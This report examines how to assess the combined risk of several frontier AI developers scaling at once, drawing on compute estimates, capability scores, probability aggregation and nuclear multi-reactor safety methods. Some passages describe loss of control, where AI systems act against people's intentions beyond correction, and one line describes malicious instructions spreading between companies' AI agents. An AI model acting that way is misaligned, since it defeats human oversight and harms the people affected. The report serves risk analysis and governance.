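# Assessing the cumulative risk of several frontier AI developers scaling at once

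## What cumulative risk means and why single-developer assessments miss it

Cumulative risk in artificial intelligence (AI) is the likelihood and severity of harm from the combined activities of all frontier developers over a stated period, including their effects on one another. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

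Suppose five frontier developers are each about to release a new model. Each company runs its tests, applies its own rules and judges its model acceptably safe. All five judgements may be right, but they don't show that the five releases together are acceptably safe, and nobody has assessed that. If each model carried an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be close to 5%. A society willing to accept a 1% risk might well reject a 5% risk.

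Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model; running the same chips for twice as long roughly doubles it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for filters on its answers, controls on who is exempt from those filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

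A model that can talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen illustrates the difference between absolute, marginal and cumulative risk. Its absolute risk is the total risk it poses, without comparison to a baseline, such as the chance that somebody uses it to start an outbreak this year. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline situation. If three rival models already give the same help, that addition may be close to zero. The cumulative risk is the chance that somebody starts an outbreak with any of the four models, including any increase in that chance because competition led the four companies to loosen their safeguards.

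### One model, one company at a time

General risk management developed around the single organisation, which defines the boundary of its own system, decides how much risk it can bear, and then identifies, analyses and reduces the risks inside that boundary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) goes through the stages of this process and lists what remains unresolved for frontier AI.

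One of their entries concerns aggregation, the step in which a risk manager combines separate risks into a judgement about the whole. Older industries have methods for this, such as taking a weighted sum, modelling how one risk feeds another, or accepting more risk in one place in exchange for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues find that in AI developers' frameworks, the step and its criteria are "often absent or left implicit".

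The finding concerns the different dangers of one system, such as its cyber risk and its biological risk, and even these are hard to add up. Financial losses, deaths, lost trust and violated rights have no common unit. Analysts can estimate some of them much better than others, and combining them loses information. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model whose other risks are acceptable. Extending the finding from one company to the whole industry is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a company that hasn't totaled its own risks can't supply that figure for an industry total.

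In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, but outsiders can't add up risk tolerances that the companies haven't stated.

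The companies' thresholds also don't share a scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the additional harm one would expect, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues propose translating all such language into expected harm per year, which would at least provide a common scale. But they add up harm only across the ways of attacking with a given model, not across developers. They also describe their input values as illustrative.

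Most current assessments also test models in isolation, and Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for settings where several AI systems interact are underdeveloped.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company now promises every three to six months, come closest to a wider view. They cover all its publicly available models, plus internal ones that could pose significant further risk, and Williams and Freund note that they assess overall as well as marginal risk. This widens the assessment from one model to one company, but Anthropic itself accepts that this isn't enough, since the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Williams and Freund see the reports as a place where the company could declare industry-wide risk unacceptably high even while it goes ahead. Such a declaration would be useful, but it would be one competitor's opinion of the total risk, presumably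 formed without most of its rivals' internal evidence.

The first version of Anthropic's policy counted an event as catastrophic if an AI model directly caused devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and the event "wouldn't have occurred without it". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argued early on that a family of models, each below this threshold, might exceed it together. An attacker could combine models whose developers had shown each one to be safe, or automation across many fields could do catastrophic damage over time even if no single system posed such a threat.

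The definition also misses cases where any of three rivals' models would have given an attacker the same help. Removing any one model would not have prevented the attack, so, read literally, the definition implies that none of the three caused a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's paper makes a conceptual argument and includes no measurements. It suggests building simulators of interacting models, which it calls hypothetical, and warns against relying on them as the only safeguard.

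### Four ways in which risks combine

The first two of these are close to plain arithmetic. The others are not.

- More developers mean more chances of failure. Each company that stores a powerful model is one more place from which a thief could steal it.
- Wider use exposes more people to the same kind of fault. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations does about ten times the damage in ten times as many conversations, whichever companies' products carry them.
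- Systems can interact and produce harm that none of them would produce alone. Malicious instructions could pass from one company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) to another's and keep spreading, a possibility that appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring such agents.
- Competition can weaken everybody's precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, on the ground that a lone pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

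Interaction and competition make one company's risk depend on what the others do, so separate assessments will not capture it, however careful they are. The evidence for these effects is also thinner. The insurance paper lists possible failures but doesn't count how often they happen. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Its policy change is still a documented case of a developer altering its commitments because of what rivals might do.

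The combined risk can also be lower than the separate risks would suggest. For outages, five developers may well be safer than one, because most companies that build applications on AI models keep a backup with a second provider, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out. A failure at one provider therefore wouldn't take down every application at once.

### Why the answer depends on the kind of harm

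*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system more intelligent than people. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Disturbances spread through connected systems and feedback amplifies them, and past a critical threshold one more small disturbance is enough to cause the collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to serious harm.

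The distinction was made for the extreme case, but it is also useful for lesser harms. It helps explain why the risk from the same five developers can look tolerable by one measure and alarming by another.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and people can no longer correct them, is closest to the decisive end. One such event could do so much harm that a second would add little. The relevant risk is therefore the chance that it happens at any of the five companies, so a good average across the industry offers little reassurance. Each additional company that lets highly capable systems work on their own successors adds another way for loss of control to occur.

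Misuse works differently because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. A sixth developer may therefore add little risk if its safeguards are as good as the others', but could undo much of the protection they provide if its safeguards are poor. Google DeepMind acknowledges, in a passage of its framework that Anterola and colleagues quote, that its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

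Accidents, meaning ordinary malfunctions, tend to increase as systems are used more. Adding up the companies' separate figures therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of the combined accident risk, unless the companies share a weakness.

Gradual social harm, such as the erosion of public trust or the loss of jobs faster than people can retrain, is accumulative almost by definition. Each of the five developers can truthfully call its own contribution small. Testing a single model before release will usually miss this harm, because it isn't a property of any one model.

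Kasirzadeh's main support for the accumulative route is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic upheaval and lost rights compound one another. It shows how the route could work but gives no probability, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The scenario also includes cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons, so the four kinds of harm don't divide neatly between the two routes, since misuse can contribute to a slow decline as well as cause a sudden disaster.

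Different kinds of harm call for different responses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends rapid containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, sustained monitoring for effects that build up over years, and testing before release where the consequences may be hard to reverse. A single score for all of frontier AI would hide which of these responses a government should use.

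### What an assessment has to fix before it starts

An assessor first needs a list of frontier developers, but the boundary of the frontier isn't settled. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed level of training compute, and expects the boundary to move. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats training compute as perhaps the most attractive of the cost-based measures but cautions against generic thresholds that apply to a developer as a whole. A cut-off by company size, for example, would leave out a small firm with a very capable model. The assessor must also decide whether to count models that a company uses only in-house. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the most advanced systems are often used in-house first, with little outside scrutiny.

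Definitions of which harms count also differ. California's law on frontier developers, SB-53, covers risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic's original policy referred to thousands of deaths, and its current one reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An incident that killed 60 people would meet the law's test but neither of Anthropic's, so two assessors studying the same industry could disagree about whether to count it.

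The period over which harm is counted matters just as much. Anterola and colleagues count harm per year, which suits cybercrime. The slow decline in Kasirzadeh's scenario would hardly register over one year but might outweigh all other harms over fifteen. Safety regulators in other industries have an easier task because they work with a natural unit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and anyone who knows the number of plants can work out the total risk that limit permits. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the plant-year.

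Finally, the result can depend heavily on the baseline. For cyber harm in a world without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024 as a lower bound. If AI added $10 billion of damage a year, that would be a 2% rise on the first figure, well within its margin of error, but a 60% rise on the second.

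Some companies' policies also allow a baseline in which rivals' models are already available. An assessment of all developers together can't use this baseline, because the rivals' models are part of what is being assessed. It needs a baseline that doesn't depend on the current competition, such as the models available on a fixed date. Anthropic does something like this in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which suggests measuring how much a new model helps relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

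## Measuring the combined growth of compute and capability

Estimates of the industry's combined growth start with hardware, because chips and data centres can be tracked through public information, while an unreleased model's abilities can't. An assessor counts the hardware, works out which developers use it and how much of it goes to training rather than serving users, adjusts for better algorithms, and then asks what the resulting models can do. Every step introduces errors. Nearly all the public figures for the early steps come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains databases on AI hardware and models. Its databases draw on one another, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

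### Chips, power and money

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures them in H100-equivalents. It compares the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The comparison relies on manufacturers' specifications, and real performance can differ.

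Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the total sold to 40–60 million by year-end. Most of the underlying estimates have 90% intervals that extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

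Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant. Its older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year is consistent with this, because it describes all available capacity since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge.

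Researchers can also estimate the total from data centres' power capacity. They find the sites in satellite images and permits, and often count the cooling units outside to estimate the IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computers. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Its *Methodology* gives the estimated coverage on 3 December as 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Scaling up gives a world total of about 33 GW, with a range of 19 to 50 GW. The estimate and its range both assume that the missing sites get as much computing out of each watt as the covered ones.

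Which site is largest depends on whether sites are ranked by power or by compute. By power, it is the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 MW) but more compute, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 0.82 million. About 80% of the power estimates in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two by power is uncertain. Some errors can be larger, as when Epoch AI used a formula for the wrong kind of cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

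Planned capacity needs to be counted separately from current capacity. The five largest planned sites in the same ranking would have a combined 9.1 GW on completion, about three-fifths of what all 96 tracked sites have now. But almost 2 GW of the 9.1 GW already exists at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, so adding planned capacity to current capacity would count it twice. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, though schedules still slip. For example, Microsoft paused work in January 2025 on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site, which is due to reach 2.26 GW by 2028.

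Spending can show growth before the hardware is running. Epoch AI uses a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking, which would put the 96 sites at about $570 billion. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. But spending is easy to count twice. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly all of it on rented capacity, and the cloud companies that receive this rent also report their own spending on the same data centres. An industry total should therefore include either the purchase or the rent.

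### Who uses the hardware

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most frontier developers rent their compute, so an assessor who credits the New Carlisle site to both Amazon, its owner, and Anthropic, its tenant, counts it twice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) pointed out that customers can use many of these systems remotely, so location doesn't establish who uses the compute either. Published data can also contain duplicate entries. A table of site histories that Epoch AI published in June 2026 has a row labelled as a test, with the same figures as Google's Omaha site.

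For most risks, it is better to attribute compute to its user, because the user decides what to train and which safeguards to apply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates on this basis, building on rougher ones Epoch AI published that May.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
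| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's running AI compute if the total is 16 million, and 51% if it is 12 million, so counting only these five leaves out about half of the hardware or more. Some of the rest runs recommendation systems and other software that has little to do with frontier AI, but some belongs to smaller developers of language models or runs models that anyone can download.

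The five figures rest on very different evidence. OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centres have. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. However, Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, a late surge in capacity or different accounting could explain the discrepancy, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their compute goes to their frontier laboratories.

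Estimated growth rates are less certain than estimated levels. For OpenAI, Epoch AI made a second estimate from cloud spending instead of power. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 by one method and 4.5-fold by the other. Epoch AI's researchers prefer the power-based figure because it needs fewer assumptions.

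Some compute is hard to assign to a single company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts, so it counts this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. The choice could change the estimates by 10% to 25%. This rule makes sense for measuring what a developer controls, but less sense for measuring risk, because people can misuse an OpenAI model on Microsoft's servers as well as on OpenAI's. A cumulative assessment should count this capacity once, whichever company it is assigned to.

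Data centres also change tenants faster than they change owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s. That capacity equals a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the deal moved it from one frontier developer to another without changing the industry total. Where several tenants share a site, as at Colossus 2, how they divide the capacity is often secret.

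### Training, serving and better algorithms

AI developers use their chips for experiments, final training runs, and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Final training runs are probably the smaller part of the research half, since experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

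The split between inference and research compute matters because inference exposes people to current models, while research produces new ones. But a developer that controls its chips can move them from serving users to training for a new project, so all of its capacity is relevant to how large a model it could train.

Inference capacity may also be growing faster than the chip count suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while chips' capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and communication between chips, which newer hardware has also improved.

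The usual measure for individual models is training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known run used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train xAI's Grok 4, which was released in summer 2025. Larger runs may be unrecorded, because little compute data is available for closed models after early 2025. The series therefore lacks the models that matter most to an assessment in late 2026.

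A rough calculation shows how large an undisclosed training run could be. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, each capable of 1.98×10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.2×10²¹ in total. If a training run achieved 30% of that in practice, the site could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine days, and a 100-day run would use about eleven times as much compute as Grok 4's. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run has happened, and a site this size may well divide its chips among many jobs. But the lack of a published figure above 5×10²⁶ operations is little evidence that training compute has stopped growing.

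Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor, which is how many times more compute a reference year's methods would need for the same result. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold (an invented figure), effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If efficiency only doubles each year, effective compute grows tenfold. After three years, effective compute is 3,375 times the original amount under the first assumption and 1,000 times under the second, so a modest disagreement about algorithmic progress can more than triple the estimate.

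The efficiency factor is hard to estimate, partly because it varies with the task. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. This range gives some idea of the variation, but it can't simply replace the missing factor for training, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and concerns serving users.

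The industry's total effective compute also depends on which developers have the better method. Suppose five developers each have one unit of training compute. If one of them finds a way to triple its training efficiency and keeps the method secret, total effective compute rises from 5 to 7. If the method leaks or is published and all five can use it, the total rises to 15, even though the number of chips is the same in both cases.

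### Capability and the distance between rivals

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on 16 September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. If the top score rises by roughly a point a month, Anthropic was about two months behind. On the software engineering version of the index, however, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. Because the margins are small and the order changes with the subject, it is safer to treat the two companies as level than to name a leader.

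ECI scores can't be meaningfully added across developers. Two models that each score 160 aren't equivalent to one that scores 320, and together they may be no more capable than either alone. An assessor can instead report the highest score, the number of developers above a given score, and how fast scores rise.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The leading open-weight model by that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The lag may well differ in other fields. It limits how long companies' safeguards can restrict misuse of a new capability, because once an open-weight model catches up, an attacker can run it without the filters and account checks that a company applies to its own service.

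Chinese developers appear further behind in compute than in capability. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, close to the single-site record of August 2024, so Horinger is more than two years behind. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Chinese developers have other sites, including a larger one that Alibaba runs at Zhangbei. Still, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, yet a Chinese model trails by only months in capability. An assessor who left out developers with little hardware would miss some that are close to the frontier.

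### Four aggregates that can move separately

Total compute, the size of the largest project, the number of developers above a threshold and the rate of change all describe combined growth, but they can give different results. Suppose one industry has five developers with one unit of compute each, and another has a single developer with five units. Every developer's compute triples each year, and a developer needs 10 units to train a model capable of serious harm.

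| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in either industry | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| Largest project, five developers | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Largest project, one developer | 5 | 15 | 45 | 135 |
| Number above 10 units, five developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Number above 10 units, one developer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two industries have the same total and the same growth rate throughout. The single developer crosses the threshold by the end of the first year. The five developers hold 9 units each after two years, just below the threshold, and all of them cross it by the end of the third. A regulator who tracked only the total would see no difference between the industries. A regulator who counted developers above the threshold would find none in the divided industry for the first two years, then all five in the third.

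Dividing a quantity equally among n developers delays the crossing by ln(n)/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor and ln is the natural logarithm. For five developers whose holdings triple every year, the delay is about a year and a half. With sixfold growth, as in 2023, it would be less than eleven months. The same formula applies to measurement error. When holdings triple every year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 misdates a crossing by more than four months.

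Uncertainty of that size is already enough to change how many developers exceed a compute threshold. If the threshold were a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the central estimates would put three developers above it and Meta 4,000 short. Within the 90% intervals, the number above it could be anywhere from two to four.

Real growth rates also differ. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the quarterly additions to the world's supply grew about 2.5-fold a year. The leading developers cannot outgrow the world total indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold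 a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 80% within five years, and after that their growth would depend on the growth of the whole supply.

Accidents rise with use, so accident risk should be tracked using the developers' combined compute, especially the part used to serve users. Counts of conversations or agent tasks would be better if companies published them.

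For loss of control, the size of the largest project suggests when the danger might first arise, and the number of developers above the threshold suggests how many separate chances there are for it to happen afterwards. In the example, the concentrated industry reaches the danger sooner, while the divided one reaches it later but then has five developers that could each lose control. A cap on the compute of each project would slow the largest one, but total compute could still grow through additional projects.

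For misuse, the natural starting point is the threshold count, adjusted for how well each model is protected. An open-weight release should count for more than another closed model, because many people can then run copies the developer can't control. The total is a poor guide to whether an attacker can get hold of one dangerous model.

Gradual social harm depends on both the total amount of change and how fast it happens. Society can absorb a given amount of automation more easily over twenty years than over two, because retraining workers and passing laws take time no matter how fast compute grows.

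### Tracking risk across developers

None of these aggregates measures safeguards. The most systematic attempt to include them comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area it calculates a Risk Index from a model's capability score and its safety score. A very capable model that refuses dangerous requests can therefore have a lower index than a weaker one that doesn't.

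The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area. The index for DeepSeek's models rose and then fell in three areas, and the index for xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control. Models trained to reason at length were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so they accounted for most of the worst combinations of high capability and low safety.

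The refusal data are probably more useful for a cumulative assessment than the index, because attackers look for the weakest safeguards. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time.

The headline figures record the highest index so far, so they can't fall even if every developer improves its safeguards. They are closest to the largest-project aggregate and don't add anything up across companies. The index isn't a probability, so a 50% rise doesn't mean loss of control became 50% more likely. It also doesn't account for how many people use a model or how systems affect one another. The loss-of-control score relies partly on a test of honesty, which is an indirect sign at best. Most of the models that matter in late 2026 are newer than the first report.

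The World Internet Conference combined published safety tests, records of public incidents and expert judgement to rank kinds of risk instead of models. It considers crime and other misuse, false information, and failures of critical systems the most pressing because all three have already caused considerable harm. Including incidents brings the assessment closer to actual damage, but the records are patchy. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

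Surveys can partly fill that gap. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026. Epoch AI reported that the share who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. That is some evidence against a rapid rise in everyday cyber harm while models' cyber capabilities were improving quickly. But a survey of the general public would probably miss a small number of severe attacks on companies or infrastructure.

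## Combining the risks of several developers into one estimate

Compute totals and capability scores show how fast the industry is growing, but neither is a probability of harm. To estimate cumulative risk, an assessor needs the probability that each developer causes a given kind of harm over a given period, and a rule for combining these probabilities. The rules are fairly simple, and nuclear engineers have used them for decades. It is harder to find probabilities reliable enough to be worth combining.

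### Independent developers

Suppose again that five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer gets through the year safely with a probability of 99%. The chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or 95.10%, which leaves a 4.90% chance of at least one disaster. For any number of independent developers with risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ:

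P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Adding the five risks gives 5%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two failures twice. The error is trivial for small risks, but at 20% each, adding gives 100% while the formula gives 67%.

Even if nobody knows how the developers' failures are related, the chance of at least one failure must lie between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks (or 100%, if the sum is higher). If each of the five developers has a 1% risk per year, the chance is 1% if they always fail in the same years and 5% if no two ever fail in the same year. If one developer had a risk of 3% and the other four had 0.5% each, the limits would be 3% and 5%.

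Assuming independence gives 4.90%, almost the upper limit of 5%. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence can therefore overstate the chance of at least one failure by up to a factor of five, but can understate it only slightly. This holds only if each developer's 1% already includes the effect of the other developers. If competition led all five to cut corners and doubled each one's risk, the limits would move from 1% and 5% to 2% and 10%, and no rule for combining the original 1% estimates could correct for that.

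### One cause, several failures

Developers' failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a flaw in software that all five use could affect them all. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because of one shared weakness or event. Their simplest way to calculate the effect of such failures is the beta-factor model, which divides each system's risk into a share β (beta) from causes common to all the systems and a remainder from causes that affect that system alone.

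Suppose, for illustration, that β is 30%. Each developer's 1% risk then consists of 0.3% from the shared cause and 0.7% from its own causes. A year passes without a disaster only if the shared cause doesn't occur and all five developers avoid their own failures. The chance of that is 0.997 × 0.993⁵, or 96.26%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 3.74%.

The shared cause, however, raises the chance of two or more failures from about 0.10% to 0.35%. With independent developers, two of them would have to fail in the same year by coincidence. With the shared cause, there is a 0.3% chance that it occurs and affects everybody, and coincidences add the other 0.05%.

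| Share of each developer's risk from the shared cause | At least one failure | Two or more failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.90% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 4.52% | 0.18% |
| 30% | 3.74% | 0.35% |
| 50% | 2.96% | 0.52% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The average number of failures is about 0.05 a year in every row. A shared cause concentrates the failures in fewer years, with more failures in each. For harm that adds up, such as ordinary accidents, the relevant figure is the average, which an assessor can get by adding the developers' separate figures, even without knowing β.

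For other harms, the distribution of failures matters. If a single loss of control could be irreversible, the chance of at least one failure matters most. If emergency services, software vendors or hospitals could cope with one serious incident but not several at once, the chance of two or more also matters. If five developers moved to the same vulnerable software, an assessor who reported only the chance of at least one failure would record an improvement from 4.90% to 3.74%. But the chance of multiple failures would have more than tripled, and the chance of all five failing in the same year would have risen from one in 10 billion to about one in 330.

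### From one reactor to the whole site

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem because most nuclear power plants have two or more reactors. In probabilistic safety assessment, their main tool, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, work out which safety systems would have to fail for the event to damage the reactor's core, and calculate how often that would happen. For decades they did this for one reactor at a time. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* (2019), they implicitly assumed that everything else on the site was safe while they analysed each reactor.

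A 1983 study of the planned two-reactor Seabrook Station in the United States was an early exception. It estimated the frequency of core damage at one reactor at 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about once in 4,300 years. Doubling this gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the site, but that counts twice any accident that damages both reactors. The study estimated the frequency of such accidents at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so its figure for the site was 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. If one particular reactor suffered core damage, the chance that the other did too was therefore about 14%.

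Assuming the two reactors were independent would have caused an error of only 7% in the site total, but it would have underestimated the frequency of double accidents by a factor of about 600 (2.3 × 10⁻⁴ squared is about 5 × 10⁻⁸). The result surprised the analysts, since the reactors shared little equipment. But they did share a location and a power grid, and earthquakes accounted for 86% of the double accidents. The analysts had assumed that an earthquake that broke one component would break every similar component at both reactors, which probably overstates the risk. Even without earthquakes, double accidents would have been about 85 times as frequent as independence implies.

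Sharing equipment can make the link much stronger. At a pair of similar two-reactor plants with many shared systems, the chance that core damage at one reactor would extend to the other was 67%, even though the analysts left out earthquakes and fires. Sharing can also prevent accidents, because one reactor can borrow the other's backup equipment. The 67% figure alone doesn't show that benefit, so the IAEA recommends reporting it alongside the frequencies of single, multiple and total accidents.

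The Seabrook study had few successors until the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the resulting tsunami flooded its electrical equipment. All three operating reactors suffered core damage. Damage at one unit also made conditions worse at others. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 interfered with the recovery work, and hydrogen from Unit 3 flowed into the building of Unit 4, which was shut down for inspection, and exploded there. In *Status of Site-Level (Including Multi-Unit) Probabilistic Safety Assessment Developments*, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) concluded from the accident that sources of radiation on one site can interact significantly and that simultaneous accidents can strain shared equipment and staff. The IAEA's first project on the subject ran from 2012 to 2015, as Coman and Poghosyan (2018) report in *IAEA Project*.

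The method that the IAEA set out in 2019 has eight steps:

1. Choose the scope and the measures of risk, such as the yearly frequency of core damage at one or more reactors.
2. Complete an ordinary assessment of each reactor.
3. Sort the events that could start an accident by whether they affect one reactor or several.
4. Model how each event could lead to core damage, at one reactor and at several.
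5. Model how core damage could lead to a release of radioactive material.
6. Estimate how much material each accident would release, and when.
7. Estimate the effects on people's health.
8. Combine the results for the whole site and interpret them.

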